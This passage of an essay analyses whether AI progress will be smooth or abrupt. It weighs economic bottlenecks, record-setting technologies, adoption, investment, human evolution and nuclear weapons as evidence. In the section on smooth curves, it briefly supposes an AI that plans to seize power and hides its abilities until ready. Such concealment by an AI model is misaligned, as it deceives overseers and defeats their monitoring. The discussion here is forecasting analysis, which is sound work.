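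Besiroglu thinks bottlenecks are much less of an obstacle, and argues that AI could raise output ten- or a hundredfold even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. Under the formula with moving inputs, if AI made three quarters of costs vanish, a tenfold gain would need an elasticity of about 0.4 and a hundredfold gain about 0.7. If inputs stayed where they were, the same elasticities would give gains of only about 2.5 and 25 times. This ignores any extra investment that the higher output would fund, so it is somewhat unfair to Besiroglu, but it shows how much the dispute depends on an uncertain elasticity.

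The evidence on the elasticity of substitution between tasks is indirect. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between machines and labour, and argue that the elasticity between tasks should be even lower. They also note that the share of US business income paid for information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power. In the constant-elasticity formula, an activity that gets cheaper loses share only if the elasticity is below 1. But the share rose during the late 1990s, from about 3.7%, which doesn't fit a constant elasticity below 1 unless something else, such as a wave of new uses, also pushed it up.

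Elasticity presumably depends on how broad the metric is. Two brands of scooter are close substitutes, so a much cheaper brand should take over most of the market and lower the average price of scooters. Scooters and electricity are poor substitutes, so the same brand would have little effect on the cost of living. An estimate for the whole economy is therefore little help in predicting how much a jump in one product would affect its own industry.

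Bottlenecks also make losses larger than gains. Jones warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and that damage to a single link can do great harm. In the 5% example with fixed proportions, making the activity 100 times cheaper gains 2.6 years of progress. Making it 100 times more expensive raises the cost of everything to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.95$, which undoes 90 years of progress. A narrow jump in an ability to do harm might therefore move a broad metric a long way, even when an equally large jump in a useful ability would hardly move it.

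### The last bottleneck

Now suppose that an economy consists of 20 activities, each accounting for 5% of costs and used in fixed proportions, and that they become 100 times cheaper one after another. The first improvement gains 2.6 years on the broad metric. After ten, the total gain is about 34 years, as in the 50% example. After nineteen, total cost is $0.05 + 0.95/100 = 0.0595$ of its original level. The last improvement cuts it to 0.01, a further 5.95-fold gain, or 90 years.

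The twenty narrow jumps are all the same size, but the last produces a jump in the broad metric about 35 times as large as the first does. Besiroglu makes this point against Clancy, arguing that if some tasks are very hard to automate, they hold back the gains from automating the others, and growth may spurt when the hard tasks are finally automated. So even if many past narrow jumps left the broad metric smooth, that is weak evidence about the effect of the next one unless the forecaster knows how many bottlenecks remain.

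The last bottleneck might be removed slowly. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only after the last bottlenecks are gone.

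*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that disagreement over weak links largely explains why AI researchers expect so much more growth than economists do. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

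### Records set by the best of several technologies

A cost index averages costs over many activities. Other broad metrics are records, such as the speed of the fastest way across the Atlantic, and these can jump even if no technology has jumped.

When one smoothly improving technology overtakes another, the overall record ordinarily doesn't jump, because the two are equal at the moment of crossing. The record only starts to rise faster, as the altitude record did with rockets. Jones and Tonetti prove something similar about automation. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine exactly when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than people do.

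This changes if something keeps the new technology out of the contest until after it has overtaken the old one. An aeroplane that can fly only halfway across the Atlantic holds no record for crossing it, however fast it is. Suppose that the new technology would have drawn level in year $t_c$ but can't compete until year $t^*$, and that it improves $m$ times as fast as the old one, both in a straight line. On the day it enters, the record jumps by

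$$(m-1)(t^*-t_c) \text{ years.}$$

Grace explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight this way. Passenger liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph (26 knots), roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles.

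John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in about 16 hours in June 1919. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean.

The formula roughly reproduces that figure. Aeroplanes went from 26 knots to 106 in 16 years, a gain of 5 knots a year. The jump of about 80 knots equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, so ships had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year. Aeroplanes were improving about 22 times as fast, and each year that their short range kept them out of the record added about 21 years to the eventual jump. Over 16 years, that makes about 340. The airspeed record itself did nothing unusual in 1919. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in that record between 1903 and 1976, in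 1956.

The intercontinental missile is a more extreme case, because for a missile range and speed are nearly the same thing. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and cut the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts puts the jump in payload speed at about 500 years. The last aeroplane to cause a jump in that record, the Lockheed Constellation of 1945, flew at 288 knots.

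A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be going fast enough when its engine stops to coast the rest of the way. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance $R$ at a ground speed of $\sqrt{gR/2}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of 7,000. A ballistic missile could not cross the Atlantic at the speed of an aeroplane, so the first one to cross was bound to beat the aeroplanes of the 1950s by thousands of knots, however gradually rockets had improved.

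Grace adds that the jump wasn't inevitable. If aeroplanes had improved as fast as rockets, they might already have been flying at such speeds by the time a missile could cross an ocean. But anyone who watched both trends could have seen that rockets were gaining, worked out the speed that an ocean crossing requires, and predicted a jump around the year rockets would reach it.

The evidence for smooth progress is weaker for rockets than for aeroplanes. In 1942 the German V-2 put the altitude record 120 years ahead of its trend. This doesn't settle whether rockets themselves improved smoothly, because the record covers different technologies and a gun held it before the V-2. The explanation doesn't depend on smooth progress in rockets, though, since the required speed alone is enough to force the jump.

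These cases show that a broad record can jump even when each technology improves smoothly. Besides the trend in each technology, a forecaster needs to know what is keeping the faster-improving one from setting the record, and how far ahead it will be when that obstacle is gone.

### Gradual adoption

One success is enough to set a record. Alcock and Brown broke the transatlantic speed record in a single day, but people kept crossing by ship, so the average traveller's speed hardly changed. Averages, total output and most measures of cost change only as people adopt the new technology, so a sudden jump in a record becomes a gradual change in these broader measures.

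Suppose that the 90-year gain from the example with elasticity 2 arrives evenly over 30 years. The broad metric then gains three years on its old trend each year, and its growth rate rises from 2% to about 8%. Such growth would be exceptional, but yearly readings would never show a jump of more than three years. To produce a jump of at least ten years, which is AI Impacts' cut-off, the technology would have to spread fully within nine years. With elasticity 1, it would have to spread within about 14 months. With fixed proportions, even overnight adoption would produce too small a jump. If the fixed-proportions gain were spread over 30 years, annual growth would rise from 2% to less than 2.2%, a change few people would notice.

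Past technologies often took decades to affect the wider economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones, who notes that Edison's experiments with electric lighting were just getting under way in the 1870s and that electrification took another fifty years to transform factories and cities. Average US income per person has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers. Electricity was important, but its gains came so slowly, and alongside so many other inventions, that the growth record shows no break.

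Slow adoption can also make the eventual gain larger. Part of the delay is the time workers need to move to the tasks that remain, and in Jones and Tonetti's example of automated thinking, the gain is 19% without that move and 78% with it. Investment can add to the gain too, because higher productivity lets an economy build more machines and factories, whereas Hulten's theorem assumes a fixed supply of capital. For the US economy from 1948 to 1966, Hulten found that counting this extra capital raised productivity's contribution to growth from 1.42% to 2.67% a year.

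AI might spread faster than electricity did. Besiroglu argues that past automation took over small segments of production at a time and required many expensive changes elsewhere in the economy at once. An AI that could do everything a person can might instead take over many tasks together and require fewer other changes. This is plausible for office work, where a new program can replace an old one, but less plausible for a factory or a hospital, where the buildings, machines and rules would still have to change before most of the gain arrived.

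Whether a ramp looks like a jump also depends on how often people measure. The 30-year ramp with elasticity 2, if measured once a decade, would show a 30-year jump at each measurement until forecasters adopted the new trend. AI Impacts' series on book production has one measurement every 50 or 100 years, so a technology that spread in thirty years could look the same as one that spread overnight.

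## Why the measures people care about may move more smoothly

Slow adoption spreads out the gain from a technology after it arrives, and investment can spread it out beforehand. If people can see that an advance would be very valuable, they may pay for an early version whose high cost uses up much of the gain. Measures of value would then jump less often than measures of technical performance, though one argument for sudden change from AI assumes the opposite.

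### Payoff thresholds

A payoff threshold is a level of performance at which the value of a technology rises sharply. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island. If the island is 50 miles away, increasing a boat's range from 49 to 51 miles makes the trip possible. Steady technical progress in AI might similarly cause a sudden change in economic value, or in somebody's ability to take over the world.

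Feedback can produce especially sharp thresholds. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, their number falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 times it grows by about the same factor. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to argue against the idea that AI systems will become gradually more useful for improving AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), is unsure that the comparison fits, because an AI that makes a small improvement to itself keeps it, so nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons.

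### Paying for an early version

AI Impacts replies to the boat example with one about guns. Suppose guns currently fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun is a hundred times as useful if it fires just over 500 metres per second instead of just under. Otherwise, extra speed is only slightly useful. A maker can charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so it is worth building even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much. When it appears, the speed of guns jumps fivefold. But makers earn hardly any more per dollar spent than before, and buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price.

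For example, suppose an ordinary gun costs $100 and is worth about that to its buyer, while a faster gun is worth $10,000. If the cost of building the faster gun falls by 10% a year, makers can start selling it when the cost drops just below $10,000. The cost then takes 44 years to reach $100, so value for money rises a hundredfold over that period instead of in a day.

AI Impacts presents this as theory and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it, though nuclear weapons seem to fit. The theory depends on people foreseeing the benefit. Sailors who know about the island can load a small boat with extra food and water, or risk several boats, long before the crossing is easy. If nobody knows the island exists, nobody attempts an early crossing, and the whole benefit comes when a boat first happens to land there.

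Effort must also be able to produce progress. A gunmaker may get higher projectile speeds from costlier steel or a longer barrel. But if higher speeds require a propellant that nobody has discovered, gunmakers may not know what to spend their money on.

Competition matters too. Suppose the main expense is a single research project, the finished design is worth $V$, and the cost $C$ of the project falls over time. If several firms are racing, one of them will do the research as soon as $C$ drops just below $V$, because a firm that waits loses the prize. A firm without rivals can wait for the cost to fall further. If $r$ is the interest rate and $g$ is the rate at which the cost falls, both compounded continuously, the firm earns most by waiting until

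$$\frac{C}{V} = \frac{r}{r+g}.$$

With interest at 5% a year and costs falling by 10% a year, this means the firm waits about 11 years, until the design is worth a little over three times what the project costs. So without competition, value for money does jump, but by far less than a hundredfold.

This theory seems to conflict with AI Impacts' other claim, that an important technology would abruptly raise the ability to make a profit. Whether it does depends on whether the main expense is research or production. If each fast gun is expensive to make, profit hardly changes when the gun appears. If the research is expensive but each gun is cheap to make, the owner can suddenly make a large profit on every gun, and any measure of profit that leaves out development costs will jump. Software is usually like this, since developers spend heavily on the first copy and very little on each later one.

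### Opportunities that people discover late

In the gun example, value for money would instead jump a hundredfold if nobody noticed that 500 metres per second mattered until the faster gun cost only $100 to build. In general, the size of the jump is the payoff divided by the cost when somebody notices the opportunity. If the cost falls by 10% a year, the jump doubles for every six or seven years that people overlook the opportunity.

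Better algorithms could produce jumps like this. A program that compares every item in a list with every other item needs about $n^2$ steps for $n$ items. A better method might need only $n \log_2 n$. That is about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items, and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. If lists have been getting longer, a late discovery brings a bigger jump than an early one. Christiano has said he knows of no such case with a significant economic effect, and that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common.

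Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raises the same possibility for AI in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Computing power has been getting cheaper very quickly. If new ideas and computing power can replace each other, cheap computing should smooth out the effect of occasional ideas. If ideas instead make computing power more useful, people who discover an idea late can immediately apply it with far more computing power. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from the first case towards the second.

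AI Impacts considers a version of this worry in which more hardware suddenly makes AI much better. If adding hardware were a cheap way to improve AI, developers would presumably already be using a lot of it, unless the opportunity itself appeared suddenly, for example because someone found a single algorithm for intelligence. AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare. This is a reason to think such a discovery is unlikely, but the jump would be just as large if it happened.

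### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's case for smooth progress rests on investment and on the claim that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people want the thing, somebody will therefore make the worse version first. In the essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss, Christiano argues that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly worse one that would already transform the world.

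Yudkowsky largely accepts that worse versions come first, but he argues that a version with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The first nuclear reactor was almost ready an hour before its chain reaction started, but an almost-ready reactor isn't almost as useful as a working one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not just slightly slower versions of it. Yudkowsky also points to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which only became good enough to start replacing other methods in its second version.

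People who agree that the slightly worse AI will come "before" may also disagree about how long before. Five years would give people time to invest in it and use it widely, but if the gap is five days, progress may be perfectly continuous and still give no useful warning.

Christiano explains many historical jumps by arguing that too few people were working on the problem to make the smaller improvements in between. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, a version of the earlier program MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do equally well. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view, but Christiano replied that the task had little economic value and that few people had worked on it. He agreed that his view relies on the most transformative AI coming from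 a very well-funded line of research. Important applications that came from clever ideas in neglected fields would seriously challenge it.

This makes Christiano's claim testable, but smooth progress may be part of the reason a field is crowded. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract many workers, while a field whose next advance needs one rare idea may attract few. The number of people working on AI is therefore good evidence about how AI is improving now, but weaker evidence that no large improvement remains.

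Success can also be abrupt despite heavy investment. Suppose a hundred firms each spend $1 million on an independent 1% chance of a design worth $100 million. Their total spending equals the expected value of the prizes, as the investment argument implies. Yet there is a 37% chance that all the firms fail, and any firm that succeeds gets a hundred times its money back. The argument limits the average return across all attempts, but it doesn't show that progress comes in small steps.

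### Averages over broad fields

As in the scooter example, progress looks jumpier the more narrowly someone defines a field. If a broad field has a hundred equally important parts, a doubling in one raises the average by only 1%.

A critic of Christiano's model accepted this point but asked how to weight the parts. The impact of inventions may be heavy-tailed, with a very few inventions accounting for much of the total. In that case, an average over many fields still jumps if it gives important inventions more weight. As an extreme case, suppose the share of inventions with an impact above $x$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{x}$. The combined impact of a large collection is then, on average, only about twice that of its largest member, however many inventions it contains.

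The real distribution may be much less extreme. Christiano thinks start-ups that make rapid, unpredictable progress account for a very small share of technological progress by any measure. If so, averaging should remove most jumps. But the past can be a poor guide to the largest event in a heavy-tailed distribution, because the next record may be much larger than the last. The critic added that economic trends reflect people and markets, and can't reveal undiscovered facts about physics or mathematics.

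### Smooth curves found afterwards

Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth metrics are the ones that matter. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although nobody can measure it well. Researchers publish a minor paper when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200. Years later, someone finds the right metric and shows that growth was smooth throughout.

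There was a similar argument about OpenAI's GPT models. The commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that they had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that a perplexity score doesn't show why a model should be useful at one level and nearly useless at a slightly worse one. GPT-3, released in 2020, had gained abilities that researchers hadn't predicted from its score. Yudkowsky called it a "shell game" to point to such smooth trends and then expect the abilities people care about to improve smoothly too.

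Christiano offered to predict the number of jobs AI does, the dollars people pay for it, or scores on any benchmark then in use. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. This answers the complaint about hindsight well, since jobs and dollars are real consequences and Christiano would make his predictions before the results were known.

But this doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expects economic measures to stay smooth, though for different reasons. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the cars work. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when testing and approval take months. An AI that planned to seize power might also hide its abilities until it was ready. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he predicts that world output will stay on its trend until the world abruptly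 ends.

If investment has smoothed a value metric, early versions of the technology are already doing expensive but useful work. But if regulation or concealment has smoothed it, the technology may be far ahead of what the metric shows. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the systems can do, what they cost, and why people aren't using them.

### Humans and other apes

The difference between humans and chimpanzees is hard to reconcile with smooth progress. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and about seven million years of evolution separate the two species from their common ancestor. Yet humans have built nuclear plants and spaceships, while chimpanzees have built nothing even a tenth as impressive. According to Alexander, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but without any comparable result.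 If a modest change to the brain produced such a large gain in ability, a modest change to an AI system might too.

Christiano answers that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, not for technology or science. For a chimpanzee, surviving and reproducing depended very little on an ability to do science. Progress can be smooth on the measure that a process is improving and very abrupt on others. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise much more steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything before.

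AI Impacts gives a similar answer and infers that if a process had selected for human-like success, it could presumably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains all the human advantage. Much of that advantage may come from language, which lets a group share its inventions.

Yudkowsky grants that progress should look different when people select for general ability, but he thinks human evolution still shows that small changes can produce large gains. Evolution improved human brains for making handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same kind of brain could also build a nuclear plant. Evolution adds only a limited number of genes at a time, so some fairly small change to an ape must have let it master a vast range of new subjects, and AI developers might find a similar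 change.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo splits Christiano's answer into two claims. The first is that apes could easily have become better at culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, if evolution had selected for it. The second is that AI developers won't overlook similarly simple and powerful changes. Ngo gave the first claim about a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15%.

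Ngo considers three reasons why chimpanzees might lack advanced culture:

- Culture may be of little use until an animal has other skills (40% likely to be the main reason).
- Evolution may have missed an easy gain, perhaps because language needs both a speaker and a listener, who must also trust each other (45%).
- Culture may require complicated mental abilities that are hard to evolve (15%).

Christiano's answer works well only if evolution missed an easy gain. Ngo uses simple arithmetic about copying to support the idea that culture becomes useful abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure in a chain of learners comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. A small improvement in copying can therefore let knowledge last much longer. But one reader of Ngo's post pointed out that skills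 differ in difficulty. Animals might become able to pass on fishing long before they could pass on house-building, so the number of skills they share could still grow gradually.

As for developers, Ngo notes that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Developers may also train AI systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks. If they select for test scores, then by Christiano's own principle progress should be smooth on the tests, but other abilities may change abruptly.

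Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo was wrong to treat evolution as a careless version of a human developer. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra may learn it surprisingly fast, because they already know much of the necessary mathematics from physics. The earlier absence of culture was not a failure of evolution, just as not knowing algebra before studying it was not a failure by the physicist. Shah's point supports Christiano's argument for any ability that developers want and can measure, but much less for abilities that they don't measure or would prefer a system not to have, such as skill at deception.

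*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to treat the human case as special. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives but pass on little besides their genes. Humans found a way to pass on what they learn too. The gain was so large only because so much learning had been lost with each generation. Language models already learn from the writing of earlier generations, so AI has had at least part of this gain.

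Ngo made only a small update towards expecting very fast progress, because the arguments are speculative and cover only some of the relevant factors. That seems about right. Human evolution shows that a modest change can transform outcomes that weren't being selected for. How far this applies to AI depends on how closely developers' targets match the abilities that matter.

Yudkowsky has also used evolution to question whether investors would see the payoff coming. He imagines an investor who wants the fastest animal and can copy whatever works. Until very recently, this investor would have studied cheetahs and falcons and ignored humans, because humans couldn't produce anything faster than a cheetah until they could build machines. By then, humans had taken over much of the world. General AI might likewise look like a poor investment until it was extremely powerful. Christiano replied that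 an AI doesn't have to be a good robot to be valuable, because it can help people design robots. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at research would attract enormous investment, probably years before any AI could take over the world.

### Overtaking human workers

AI Impacts notes that even if thresholds were common, we would still need a reason to expect advanced AI in particular to cross one. One possible reason is competition with people, which could create a threshold even if no level of intelligence is special in nature. In an economy that runs on human labour, a machine slightly worse than people may be worth little, while a slightly better one could replace them.

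The investment argument applies almost perfectly here, because companies know what they pay their workers and many companies compete to sell AI. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a company then switches from a worker to a machine when the machine is barely cheaper, so the switch itself saves little.

This works only if money can make up for a lack of ability. A company might run an unreliable AI many times and pay people to check its answers. But if no amount of checking makes it reliable enough, the company can't use it at any price. When a better model is reliable enough, it may cost only $1,000 a year to run. If it replaces a worker who costs $100,000 a year, the company immediately starts saving $99,000 a year. Similarly, early aeroplanes couldn't hold the transatlantic record because their range was too short.

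AI Impacts instead replies that people vary in skill. An AI that overtakes the weakest workers in a job may still be far behind the best. Even compared with one person, it will be better at some tasks and worse at others, so the person can hand over a few tasks at a time. AI Impacts would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters for almost everything.

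The speed of AI progress affects how long an AI takes to overtake all the workers in a job, as much as the range of human skill does. Suppose that the best workers get five times as much done per dollar as the worst, and that the amount an AI gets done per dollar doubles every year. The AI then goes from matching the worst worker to matching the best in about 2.3 years. If the amount doubles every three months instead, this takes about seven months. The AI could then overtake every worker between two of a company's annual staffing reviews.

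Some jobs are also hard to hand over to machines gradually. A self-driving car must be safe in every situation before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But it grants that this isn't always possible. For example, if a computer reacts very quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed.

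Alexander suggests how Christiano might extend the argument for gradual replacement to AI research. AI would take over more and more of the work, until a breakthrough that once needed an hour of human labour needed only 0.001 hours. The final step to zero would then make little difference. This is convincing as long as there are enough people to do the remaining work. But if the number of researchers stays fixed, needing 0.001 hours per breakthrough still limits them to a thousand times their original rate. Automating the remaining human work removes that limit, and progress then depends on computing power, experiments and any other inputs AI still needs.

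## Historical jumps compared on narrow and broad metrics

If the measures people care about move more smoothly, past technologies should show it. AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends into features, performance proxies and value proxies. It also sorted them by whether each describes a physical quantity, a product, an industry or society.

### Jumps by kind of metric

The counts below include jumps from unclear trends as well as robust ones.

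| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxy, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others, such as the price of books | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

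Large jumps appeared in 14 of the 24 features but in only one of the 14 other trends. If both groups were equally likely to jump and the trends were independent, a split this uneven would occur in about one in 500 collections. The one other trend with large jumps is presumably the number of books produced in Western Europe, since its five jumps, four of them large, match the last row of the table. Grace doesn't find those jumps surprising in a noisy series with so few measurements. The printing press more clearly affected the rate of progress. Book production doubled every 104 years before it and every 43 years afterwards.

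However, the trends are far from independent. Seven of the eleven product features with large jumps are either heights of structures or speeds across the Atlantic. The early pyramids produced large jumps in three of the height trends at once, and Columbus's second voyage did the same for the speeds of passengers, messages and military payloads.

The table's count of zero jumps for performance proxies is also doubtful. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of over a thousand years in cotton ginned per person per day. AI Impacts suspects that they only look like jumps because it doesn't know about earlier machines, and the table evidently leaves them out. If the heights count as one trend, the Atlantic speeds count as another, and the two gins are included, jumps appear in 9 of 19 features and 2 of 14 other trends. A split that uneven would happen by chance in about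 1 in 20 collections. This is still some evidence, but much weaker than the table's original counts.

The way the researchers chose their trends further weakens the comparison. They looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and people may notice a jump in a simple feature more easily than one in a measure of value. For example, it is easy to see that a new tower is far taller than the last one, but finding out whether books suddenly got cheaper requires a historian to study old account books. Simple features may therefore seem to jump more often partly because people are more likely to suggest those jumps to researchers.

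Value proxies, the metrics closest to what AI Impacts' argument is about, have the least data. There were only three, and none showed a jump, but Grace warns that they were especially hard to measure. The price of English books seems to have dropped sharply after the printing press arrived, but it had apparently dropped about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. That history is too short to show whether the second drop broke a trend. Seven of the 38 trends had no clear shape, usually because the data were too hard to find, and none of the seven counts as having jumped. Such a metric can appear smooth only because the data are too poor to show a jump.

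The table is weak evidence that metrics near the purpose of an activity jump less often than metrics of its side features. It does not show that narrower metrics always jump more. Measures of basic physics, such as particle energy in an accelerator, are about as narrow as a metric can be, yet they jumped less often than features of finished products.

It also compares different technologies, such as ships and cotton gins, whereas measuring pass-through requires following a single technology from a narrow metric to broader ones.

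### Nuclear weapons: energy and cost

The atomic bomb was an enormous jump on a narrow metric, explosive power per unit weight, and hardly anyone doubts that it mattered. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old rate, explosives doubled in power about every 500 years, so the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at around 7,000 years of earlier progress, or more than 3,000 on other plausible trend lines. These figures slightly understate the change, since they count the whole weight of the atomic bomb but only the filling of ordinary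 ones.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump to physics. Nuclear weapons release energy from inside the nucleus, which holds far more than the bonds between atoms that chemical explosives draw on. Uranium can yield about 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so a first bomb could waste nearly all of its potential energy and still release more per kilogram than any older explosive. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, which seems to rule out a weak first bomb. One commenter objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible, and that the United States later built a weapon with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. But even that weapon seems to have released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

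Early atomic bombs, however, provided less energy per dollar than conventional explosives. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, an additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. If the whole cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests, the average is about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent.

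These numbers are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from a story about the Nagasaki mission, in which the pilot told an admiral that his bomb cost "about $25 million". The price of TNT comes from congressional hearings on a 1918 budget bill, 27 years before the bomb, and leaves out casings and fuses, which the atomic figure includes. AI Impacts also found no long series of explosive prices, so it could not have calculated the size of a jump in years even if there had been one. Still, errors of this kind could not have hidden a jump that made the bomb a thousand times cheaper than TNT for the same energy.

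Grace (2015) argues in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that the bomb only superficially fits the theory that people build a costly technology as soon as it is barely worth the money. A few years earlier, even physicists generally thought the bomb was impossible, so nobody had spent years judging it too expensive. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it was worth a noticeable share of national income.

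A better explanation may be that the United States accepted higher costs to get the bomb sooner. According to Grace, about half the cost of the Manhattan Project came from enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, and other countries later built bombs for much less. A country at peace might have waited, picked one method, and seen a sudden drop in the cost of explosives. So the lack of a jump in cost may be due more to the war than to the technology.

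Nearly all of the improvement in cost came after the first year. In 2013 the United States had a $60 billion plan for 3,000 weapons, which AI Impacts very approximately converts to $400 per ton of TNT, about 1/42 of the cost in 1946.

### Nuclear weapons: cities, victory and bargaining power

Militaries buy explosive energy to destroy targets. With an atomic bomb, one aircraft can do the work of a conventional raid by hundreds. Because planes and crews also seemed much more expensive than bombs, Grace guessed in 2015 that the cost of delivering weapons might have changed more abruptly than the cost of the weapons themselves.

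In figures published in July 1946, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying a total of 2,100 tons of conventional bombs. Matching Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers and 1,200 tons. By this rough measure, the destruction that one bomber could cause in one flight rose by a factor of 125 to 220.

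The atomic bomb probably didn't lower the cost of destroying a city. At $25 million, a bomb saved money at Hiroshima only if each of the 220 flights it replaced would have cost more than about $114,000. Each plane would have carried about 9.5 tons of bombs, worth some $8,400 at the old price of TNT. During the fire raids of March 1945, American forces lost 22 planes in 1,595 flights, or 1.4%. With B-29s costing about $600,000 each, that loss rate adds another $8,300 per flight. Fuel, repairs, bases and pay would have had to cost nearly $100,000 per flight to make up the difference.

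This calculation includes the crews' pay but not the value of their lives. At the loss rate of the March raids, a conventional attack on Hiroshima would have meant losing three planes and perhaps thirty airmen. A commander who cared more about those men than about money could reasonably have considered the atomic bomb well worth its price.

Total destructive capacity didn't jump either. The two atomic bombs destroyed about 6 square miles of city, while the first fire raid on Tokyo had burned 15 square miles in one night. The military history *Hitting Home* describes the atomic attacks as the last stage of a campaign that had already changed from precision bombing by day to burning cities at night. In July 1945 American bombers dropped 42,700 tons of bombs on Japan. By the Survey's estimates, the two atomic bombs did as much damage as 3,300 tons of conventional bombs, or about 8% of that month's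 total. Commanders planned to reach 115,000 tons a month, enough to repeat the damage at Hiroshima about 55 times if that many intact cities had remained.

The chance of winning the war is a still broader metric, but it could not jump for the United States because it was already close to 100%. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Japan had lost most of its navy and about 90% of its merchant fleet, and its industrial output in July 1945 was around 40% of its 1944 peak. If Japan or Germany had built the bomb in 1943, the same weapon might have changed the odds completely. Measuring what a weapon adds would require knowing how much it helps a country against an equal opponent, and no war tests that cleanly.

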